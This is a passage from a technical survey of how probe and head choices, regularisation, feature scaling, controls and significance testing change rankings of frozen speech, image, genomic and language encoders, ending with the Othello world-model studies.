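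| Encoder | Linear head, its own layers (%) | Linear head, ECAPA's layers (%) | ECAPA head, linear probe's layers (%) | ECAPA head, its own layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.8 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| data2vec Large | 64.0 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| data2vec Base | 63.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 72.1 |

ECAPA-TDNN improves the average score by only 1 point when it uses the linear probe's layers, but by nearly 6 when it uses its own. The linear head gains nothing from the same change of layers. The larger head therefore helps mainly because it can use layers that don't help a linear probe on averaged frames.

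The four encoders keep their linear-probe order when ECAPA-TDNN uses the linear probe's layers, but data2vec Base moves above data2vec Large when ECAPA-TDNN uses its own layers. Though this is only one reversed pair among four encoders, the shape of the head was not enough to cause it.

### Do small heads favour large encoders?

Zaiem and colleagues argue that benchmarks with small heads favor unnecessarily large encoders. With a small head, most of the processing that makes information easy to read has to happen in the encoder, and a larger encoder can do more of it. If developers choose designs by their benchmark scores, encoders grow and need more compute to run, although a slightly larger head might have worked as well.

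In emotion recognition, all four large encoders beat their smaller versions under the linear probe, but only WavLM Large does so under ECAPA-TDNN. In intent classification, the average gap between large and small versions shrinks from 14.2 to 3.3 points. In speaker verification, where the head decides whether two recordings have the same speaker, DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 2.85%, while WavLM Large with SUPERB's older head had 2.98% and needed about 3.5 times as much computation.

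But the large versions still do better in all four intent classification comparisons, and with every head on LibriSpeech. The larger encoders produce 1,024 features instead of 768. Dubois and colleagues found that extra features help linear probes more than MLP heads, so part of the advantage may come from the number of features rather than the size of the network.

A larger head might also learn more of the task itself and rely less on the encoder. Zaiem and colleagues tested this by giving both sets of heads a plain spectrogram in place of an encoder's output. In emotion recognition, the encoders' average lead over the spectrogram shrank from 19 points with the linear probe to 7 with ECAPA-TDNN. In speaker verification, two of the nine encoders did worse than the spectrogram when both were used with the larger head.

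SUPERB also had tracks that let entrants choose their own heads, but these had no entries when Zaiem and colleagues wrote. Speech researchers still average frames in 2026. *S-JEPA* (2026) averages them when it compares a new encoder with HuBERT and WavLM at recognising a speaker's identity and gender. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) uses probes on averaged frames to choose which layer to study in each encoder. The emotion experiment suggests that a layer chosen this way may not be the best for a head that reads every frame.

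Evaluators can also assess an encoder without a head. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind RankMe to speech by measuring how many dimensions the encoder's outputs effectively use. Within a given layer, higher values correlated with better performance on downstream tasks. The measure did not reliably identify the best layer, because layers with lower values sometimes performed better.

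## How training data, regularisation and feature scaling change the order

Two evaluators can use the same kind of head on the same encoders and still rank them differently, because scores also depend on how each evaluator fits the head. Even with a linear probe, penalising large weights, rescaling the features or adding labelled examples can reverse the order of two encoders.

### How a penalty depends on scale

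A head overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new ones. The risk is greatest when the head has many weights and few training examples. A linear probe on 768 features can almost always fit 37 training images perfectly, even with shuffled labels.

Regularisation reduces overfitting, most often through a penalty on large weights. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, compare 100 encoders on satellite and aerial images. Their linear probe minimises the same quantity as logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used software library:

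mean cross-entropy + ‖W‖² / (2Cn)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, n is the number of training examples, and C is a setting the evaluator chooses. A small C means a strong penalty.

The penalty depends on the units of the features, because a feature with small values needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. Encoder A from the earlier example has a single feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time. A new encoder, E, has two features. The first is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label 70% of the time. The second is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign matches 90% of the time. The two features' errors are independent, and 100 training examples match these percentages exactly.

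The best linear rule for E follows the second feature and scores 90%, so E should beat A. Without a penalty, logistic regression finds this rule by giving the features weights of 0.085 and 22. But with C = 1 and n = 100, the penalty on the second weight alone would be 22²/200, or 2.4, more than three times the loss of a probe that ignores both features. The penalty therefore shrinks that weight to 2.8, and the first feature determines every prediction.

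| E's features | C | Effect of first feature on score | Effect of second feature on score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | no penalty | ±0.85 | ±2.20 | 90% |
| Raw | 100 | ±0.78 | ±1.96 | 90% |
| Raw | 1 | ±0.77 | ±0.28 | 70% |
| Standardised | 1 | ±0.71 | ±1.95 | 90% |

A scores 80% in all four cases, while E scores 90% in three and 70% in the other. Standardising solves the problem here because it rescales both of E's features to +1 or −1, and the penalty then affects both equally. Standardising is an affine change, so it can't affect the best score of an unpenalised probe.

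Scale can matter even without a penalty if the evaluator trains the probe by gradient descent. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the feature's value. For the same error, the effect of E's first feature on the score grows 10,000 times as fast as the effect of its second. If training stops early, the probe makes little use of the second feature, which is the better one.

### Normalising image features

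Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, found this kind of sensitivity in widely used image encoders. They tested six self-supervised encoders with the linear-probe settings published for DINO and with those published for MoCo v3. They then repeated the test with batch normalisation, which standardises each feature using the examples in the current training batch. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

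| Encoder | DINO settings | MoCo v3 settings | DINO settings, normalised | MoCo v3 settings, normalised | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 77.9 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| iBOT | 77.8 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| MSN | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 27.3 |

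DINO beats MoCo v3 by 29 points under DINO's settings and loses by 2.7 points under MoCo v3's. Switching between the two sets of settings reverses the order of 6 of the 15 pairs of encoders, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.14. After normalisation, both sets give the same order as kNN. A third set, published for MAE, already includes batch normalisation and also gives this order.

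Neither DINO's nor MoCo v3's settings penalise large weights, so the reversals come from other parts of the training recipe. The learning rates differ greatly (0.001 for DINO and 3 for MoCo v3), as do the spreads of the encoders' features, so a rate that suits one encoder can be far too high or too low for another. DINO's settings also feed class tokens from the last four layers, instead of one, into the head, but normalisation alone removed every reversal.

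Marks and colleagues also found that normalisation strongly raised accuracy for encoders with unscaled features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, but made no difference for DINO. Without normalisation, a ranking of encoders therefore partly reflects the scale of their features.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Standardising each feature can still leave information in directions with very little variance. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.999, the direction in which they differ has a variance of 0.001. In linear regression with a penalty of λ‖w‖² on the mean squared error, the penalty multiplies the coefficient along a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, the probe keeps 99% of the coefficient where the variance is 1, but only 9% where it is 0.001.

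A strong penalty keeps the probe from using information in low-variance directions, while a weak one lets it fit noise there. Encoders can differ in where their useful information lies, so one penalty may not suit them all.

Ledneva and colleagues measured the effect on their genomic models by fitting the linear probe with C set to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, using the same 11 models and 13 tasks as in their comparison of heads. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the ten pairs of rankings from these five settings.

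| Training labels | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 0.993 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 10 per class | 0.805 | 0.582 | 0.982 |
| All | 0.766 | 0.436 | 0.955 |

With all the labels, even the two most similar rankings under different penalties correlate at 0.955, lower than the 0.973 between the linear and MLP heads. On these models, changing the penalty altered the order more than adding a hidden layer did.

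Extreme values of C account for much of the disagreement between rankings. With ten labels per class, rankings from neighbouring values of C have correlations of at least 0.90, while those from 0.01 and 100 have a correlation of 0.58. Ledneva and colleagues describe a similar pattern with all the labels, though they don't publish the correlation for each pair. At C = 0.01 the penalty can suppress useful directions, and at C = 100 it barely restrains overfitting.

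Changing the regularisation parameter C affects some models more than others. Across five values of C, GenomeOcean-500M's average score stayed between 0.523 and 0.537, but LucaOne's ranged from 0.415 to 0.614. The published ranges for the other models imply that LucaOne ranks first at one value of C and ninth or lower at another.

This casts doubt on one of the reversals in the comparison of heads, in which LucaOne passed Generator-1.2B when an MLP replaced the linear probe. With its best C, LucaOne's linear probe reaches 0.614, more than its MLP score of 0.600, while Generator-1.2B's best is 0.583. The MLP may therefore have made up for a badly chosen penalty, not for a lack of linearly accessible information. HyenaDNA's gain of 0.052, the largest in that comparison, would shrink to 0.017 with its best C. (Taking the best of five scores flatters the linear probe a little.)

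With one label per class, the near-perfect agreement in a two-class task follows from the algebra. The fitted boundary always lies halfway between the two training examples, at right angles to the line that joins them, and C changes only how confident the predictions are. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Ledneva and colleagues' view that the quality of the representation dominates the ranking.

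The same problem affects satellite images. In a test of five models on five datasets, Lehmann and colleagues found that the best C was typically about 0.006 for one model and 2.5 for another, a 400-fold difference. Using scikit-learn's default of C = 1 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and by up to 7.8 points. In their main ranking, the mean scores of the top five models were only 1.2 points apart.

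One remedy is to try 40 values of C for each model and dataset, choose the best one on validation data (labelled examples kept out of the training and test sets), and then refit the probe. The search takes seconds because the encoder processes each image only once.

### More labels, different order

The best encoder for a small labelled dataset may not be the best for a large one. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained linear probes on six electrocardiogram encoders, five of them pretrained and one with random weights. They used 1%, 10% and 100% of the training labels on seven sets of diagnostic tasks. Going from 1% to 100% reversed the order of the two encoders in 18 of the 105 pairwise comparisons (17%).

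Many of these pairs had nearly equal scores, but not all. On one set of 23 heart diagnoses, the encoder HeartLang trailed CLOCS by 0.083 AUROC with 1% of the labels and led by 0.033 with all of them. A fixed penalty can't explain this, because Berger and colleagues tuned the probe again for each amount of data. One possible reason is that a probe with few labels can find only the strongest signals, while a probe with many labels can also combine weak ones. (A later section covers scores that take the whole learning curve into account.)

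Non-linear heads overfit more easily, and an MLP head can begin to overfit within a few epochs when a linear probe doesn't. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023), in *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, saw this on ImageNet with an MLP head that otherwise scored clearly higher than the linear probe. They conclude that an MLP head needs regularisation or early stopping (keeping the weights from the epoch with the best validation score).

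Training every MLP head for the same fixed number of epochs penalises the encoders on which the head overfits fastest. Picking the best epoch on the test images inflates the MLP's accuracy more than the linear probe's, because the MLP's accuracy fluctuates more during training.

### A doubtful reversal: 37 emeralds

A large reversal on a small dataset can mean very little. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, tested whether frozen encoders could help grade emeralds by their visible flaws. They had 37 photographs: 21 of clean stones, 9 of moderately flawed ones and 7 of heavily flawed ones. For each photograph, they trained a head on the other 36 and tested it on that one.

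The comparison covered four vision transformers of the same size. Two of the heads were non-linear and used decision trees. XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and a random forest averages many separately trained trees. As a control, random numbers unrelated to the photographs replaced the encoder's output. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three grades.

| Representation | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
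|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

MAE trails the supervised encoder by 0.132 under logistic regression but leads it by 0.109 under XGBoost. Hackett and colleagues suggest that MAE encodes information about the grades that a linear probe can't extract. This would fit the larger image studies, in which MAE gained more than most encoders from a more flexible head.

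Random numbers score 0.689 with XGBoost, just below MAE and above the supervised encoder. They also give the highest XGBoost accuracy of any representation, with 25 of 37 photographs correct. MAE gets 21 right, no more than labelling every stone clean would. With a random forest, which is also non-linear, the supervised encoder is ahead again by 0.110.

The sample is too small to show whether MAE is better under XGBoost. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.7 for distinguishing 7 stones from the other 30 has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than MAE's lead. Averaging over three grades reduces the error somewhat, but not enough to make the lead convincing.

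Hackett and colleagues also shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how often each encoder would score as well by chance. With XGBoost, the p-value was 0.023 for MAE and 0.121 for the supervised encoder. Each test compares one encoder with chance, so neither tests the difference between the two encoders, which the reversal depends on. Hackett and colleagues advise caution about the XGBoost results and treat them as a source of hypotheses.

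### How to test a reversal

Showing that two representations, A and B, reverse order requires separate evidence that A beats B under one head and that B beats A under the other.

Both encoders are tested on the same examples, so an evaluator should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Suppose A classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and B classifies 780. Their separate 95% intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% and 75.4% to 80.6%, overlap. But if A alone is right on 40 images and B alone on 20, the standard error of the difference is about √60/1000, or 0.8 points. The interval for A's lead is then 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. If A alone is right on 160 images and B alone on 140, the lead is still two points, but the interval is −1.4 to 5.4, which includes zero.

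Lehmann and colleagues found that the separate intervals of their ten best models overlapped in 73% of comparisons on single datasets. They point out that this overlap doesn't show whether the paired difference is significant. Berger and colleagues use paired tests and correct them for the number of comparisons. The correction matters in a ranking because 11 encoders make 55 pairs, and some will change order by chance.

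The choice of test labels can also change the order of two models with similar scores. On one set of ECG tasks, MERL scored 0.853 and KED scored 0.851. When Berger and colleagues removed the four labels with fewer than ten positive test examples, KED scored 0.862 and MERL scored 0.847.

Intervals based only on test examples leave out the randomness of training, so the evaluator should also repeat the experiment with several random seeds. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five probes on each of four pretrained encoders, which gives 20 runs for each setting. Twenty probes on a single encoder would not measure how much the result varies between pretraining runs.

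*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 medical-image encoders, using the same five seeds for each. It resampled the seeds 10,000 times, keeping all the encoders' results for a given seed together. Three encoders formed a stable leading group, but the data could not establish which of them was best.

Running more seeds doesn't correct for an unusual test set. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, studied encoders for detecting epileptic seizures in brain recordings. On a standard data split with only two test patients, the encoder BIOT scored 35.8 points higher with random weights than with pretrained ones. When they tested on each of five patient groups in turn, with one seed per group, BIOT scored 2.8 points lower with random weights.

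Each encoder and head also needs the same amount of tuning. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tries 30 random combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for both linear and non-linear heads, and picks the best using validation data. Johny and Sankoorikal likewise gave every version of their encoders the same search over 30 settings, which shrank two apparent gains of about 21 points from further self-supervised training.

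An interval for the difference between two encoders can include zero just because it is wide, so including zero doesn't prove that the encoders are equally good. Johny and Sankoorikal called a difference negligible only if its 90% interval lay entirely within three points of zero. Twelve of their 18 tuned comparisons met this standard, and the other six remained unresolved.

Random vectors used as a control, as in the emerald study, contain no information about the input, so a high score must come from chance or from a fault in the evaluation. A single draw may score well by luck, so an evaluator should draw them many times. A second control, an encoder with random weights, does pass on information about the input. Comparing it with a pretrained encoder of the same design shows what pretraining added.

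The random-weight control can score surprisingly well. In the ECG study, a random encoder beat both CLOCS and HeartLang on a set of five broad diagnoses, whether the probe was trained on 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels. The score also depends on the random encoder's architecture. Berger and colleagues tried 36 versions, and with all the labels for those five diagnoses, the ResNets averaged 0.87 AUROC and the vision transformers 0.76.

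## Whether a strong head measures the representation or itself

Controls such as random vectors and untrained encoders show how much of a score comes from chance or from pretraining, but not how much of the task the head itself has learned. A flexible head may learn a great deal from its labelled examples, so an encoder that ranks higher under an MLP head may do so because of what the head learned. Language researchers have debated this since 2019, mostly over heads that label words with their part of speech.

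### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suspected that flexible heads memorise words. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A head that recognises "dog" from its vector, and has learned that "dog" is a noun, will label it correctly even if the encoder has worked out nothing about grammar. To measure how well a head can do this, they built a control task that it can solve only by memorising:

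1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" counts as a past-tense verb.
3. Train a head of the same design on the same frozen vectors to predict these tags, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

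Each word must have the same tag wherever it occurs. If each occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would carry over to new sentences, and every head would score at chance.

Hewitt and Liang tested heads on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. Their second task was to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree (a subject's parent, for example, is usually its verb). For the control version, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules for choosing its parent: always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. The simplest head for this task is bilinear, meaning it multiplies features of the two words but has no hidden layer. The MLP heads had 1,000 hidden units.

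| Task | Head | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent word | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

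On parts of speech, adding one hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The 0.1-point gain is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds grammatical information that a linear probe can't extract. On the parent task, however, the MLP heads gain 3 to 5 points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear head probably can't extract some of the information about sentence structure, despite the MLP heads' low selectivity.

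A smaller MLP head memorises less. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, was the most popular way to constrain these heads, but it did not reliably help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Linear probes also memorise, since 71.2% is a high score for 45 randomly assigned tags.

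### Two layers of ELMo change places

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare representations. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. The table compares both layers with an untrained recurrent network that reads the same word vectors as ELMo.

| Representation | Linear accuracy (%) | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy (%) | MLP selectivity |
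|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points on accuracy under a linear probe, and the second leads by 5.4 points on selectivity. The representations and the head are the same in both comparisons, so the order changes only because the criterion does. (Replacing the linear probe with an MLP also reverses a pair on accuracy, since the untrained network moves ahead of ELMo's second layer by 0.1 points.)

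The linear probe's score on the control task is its accuracy minus its selectivity, or 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. In selectivity, the second layer loses 0.6 points on the real task but gains 6.0 because the probe does worse on the random tags, which gives it a 5.4-point lead. That lead comes entirely from words being harder to recognise in the second layer.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may have the same cause. That layer is closer to the input, so a head can recognise words more easily and use them as a shortcut to the part of speech. More recent language models show a similar pattern. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes trained to identify the current word did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network.

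The first layer is still the better choice for tagging, because someone who needs a tagger has no reason to avoid the shortcut. Selectivity matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether ELMo infers a word's part of speech from its context. For example, the untrained network has learned nothing about language and has the lowest selectivity of the three, but its accuracy nearly matches that of ELMo's second layer.

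The order also depends on the task. On the parent task, the first layer gives higher accuracy under both heads. The second layer gives higher selectivity under the MLP head (1.4 versus −1.0), but the first does under the bilinear head (6.7 versus 6.2). Hewitt and Liang, however, describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across all their heads.

### The argument for the strongest head

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a head should be weak. They start from what the score is supposed to measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a tag T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

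I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing R and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every vector. But any head's average cross-entropy can be split into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + average divergence of the head's probabilities from the true ones

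The divergence is never negative, so a head's cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error in the test data. A poor head therefore underestimates the information in R, and a better head comes closer to the true amount, so an evaluator should use the head with the lowest cross-entropy on new examples, however complex it is.

On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the head has merely learned the task, because a head can predict the tags of new examples from R only if R carries information about those tags.

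Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, encoders that lose no information tie with each other and with the raw input when the head is unlimited. This follows from the data-processing inequality. BERT, the language model they study, loses no information as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors, so it carries exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. With a perfect head, we would therefore learn something about the language but nothing about the encoder.

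### Testing the strongest heads

Real heads learn from limited data, and Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how much this matters. In 11 languages, they compared multilingual BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence, with fastText, which gives it one fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP heads of various sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy.

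BERT's vector for a word should be enough to identify the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vector holds at least as much information. But BERT was clearly ahead on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages. In English, the estimated uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish it was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the true value for BERT can't be higher than the one for fastText.

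Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. The scores of even the strongest heads they could train therefore reflected both the total information in a representation and how easily a head could learn to use it. On a second task, naming the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, BERT was ahead in all 11 languages, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

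They conclude that research should concentrate on ease of extraction, which they don't define. They warn against measuring it by the number of layers in a head, because one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. One possible definition, published the same year, is V-information, the information available to a chosen set of heads. Under this definition, the evaluator has to say which heads a user of the encoder is likely to have, instead of looking for the best head overall.

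### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for removing ambiguity. In ordinary tagging, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger has to use the context to decide. The control task gives each word a single tag, so a lookup table with no learned weights can solve it by returning the tag that each word had in training, and the most common tag for unknown words. They also object to penalising a head for memorising, since knowing a language involves remembering many words.

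Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP head often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspect that the head combined two signals, "proper noun" and "ends in -s", into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP head makes fewer errors overall, so conclusions based on it should also be wrong less often. That is a good reply if the aim is to measure information, but it doesn't address the worry that the head created the category itself.

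*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the control score, that success on random tags must come from the head alone. Its own method for extracting information from a language model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite.

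The ELMo results support this objection. The same linear design scores 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The control score therefore depends on how easily the head can recognise words in each representation, as well as on the head's capacity to memorise, so selectivity can't cleanly separate the head's contribution from the encoder's.

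Pimentel and colleagues propose changing the representation instead of the labels. Their control function replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the evaluator calculates how much information this removes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed in theory and in experiments that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is random.

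### Where the dispute settled

Belinkov's survey takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that better controls and measures make relative claims possible, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. Researchers who want to know how easily a property can be extracted should also measure how complex the head has to be, while those who want to know whether the network uses the information should intervene in the network. The survey adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

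Later work has extended control tasks beyond words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains heads to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a head could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real heads beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

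Word identity also remains a problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a head may appear to decode grammatical categories when it is mainly identifying words that tend to belong to them. It proposes an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction by reconstructing the representation from known properties.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a high probe score, and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The ELMo comparison suggests more caution, because a representation can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise.

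Much of the dispute over ranking encoders with a strong head is about what the ranking is for. Someone who plans to train an MLP head on a frozen encoder will benefit from whatever that head learns, so the right score is one from the same kind of head, measured on held-out examples. The objections to strong heads matter more when researchers use the ranking to say what each encoder has learned.

### An Othello-playing network

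Researchers can also misjudge a representation by choosing the wrong labels. The best-known example involves Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. On each move, a player traps some of the opponent's discs in a line and flips them to the player's own colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was lists of moves, such as "C5, D6". After training, only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. To test whether its hidden vectors encoded the state of the board, they trained heads to predict from those vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the percentage of squares that each head got wrong.

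| Layer | Linear probe | MLP head | Linear probe, untrained network | MLP head, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 26.4 |

The two heads rank the layers of the trained network very differently. Layer 7 is best under the MLP head and second to last under the linear probe. Of the 28 pairs of layers, 18 (64%) change order, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.31.

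The MLP head could not have computed the board by itself, because on an untrained network it performs barely better than a linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board and the representation appears to be essentially non-linear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the network's representation of the board is linear after all. They used the same network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer.

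| Head | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP head | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. They differ so much for a linear probe because of the two-sign problem described earlier. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The product *mt* is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A head that can read *m* and *t* still has to multiply them to find the colour, which an MLP head can do and a linear probe can't.

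The linear probe's scores fit this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty. A head that perfectly separated occupied from empty squares but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probe's error rates, between 20.4% and 23.1%, are only slightly lower.

Relabelling also changes how linear probes rank the layers. With the labels "black" and "white", the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes varies by less than a percentage point across the last seven of the eight layers they tested. With "mine" and "theirs", accuracy rises steadily and peaks at the seventh layer, as it does for the MLP head with "black" and "white". A large gain from a non-linear head may therefore mean only that the researcher's categories differ from the network's.

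It isn't always obvious which label is the natural one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron that equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly, and the law of gravity uses squared distance. In a benchmark, though, the user's needs usually determine the labels. If a user needs to know whether a disc is black and will attach only a linear classifier, 75% is the correct score for that purpose, even though we can learn little from it about what the network has computed.

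### Editing the board

High accuracy shows that information about the board is present in the hidden vectors. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues edited the vectors while the network was running, using gradient descent until the MLP head's output showed one disc flipped. They then let the network continue and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

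Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the hidden vectors, which gave 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

Both heads therefore passed a causal test, although only one matched the network's own format. Successful edits based on an MLP head are good evidence that the network uses the board, but they don't show that it stores the board non-linearly.

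Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network can also find legal moves without first computing the whole board. Edits to its internal board still changed its predictions at that stage. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and formed very similar features of it.

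### Information present and information used

The Othello network uses what the heads found, but other networks often don't. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a grammatical property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Heads could still learn to read the property from the networks' representations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates this problem from memorisation: control tasks deal with heads that memorise words, but only an intervention can show whether a network relies on a feature.

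*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested subject control, as in "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader has to work out that Mary is the one leaving. In a language model with 14 billion parameters, a linear probe found the answer every time, but the model itself answered correctly only 79.2% of the time. Reading the hidden vectors through the model's own output layer also gave 79.2%, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the gap. The paper claims that the probe's capacity can't explain it either, but that is less certain, because only the probe was trained on labels for this task.

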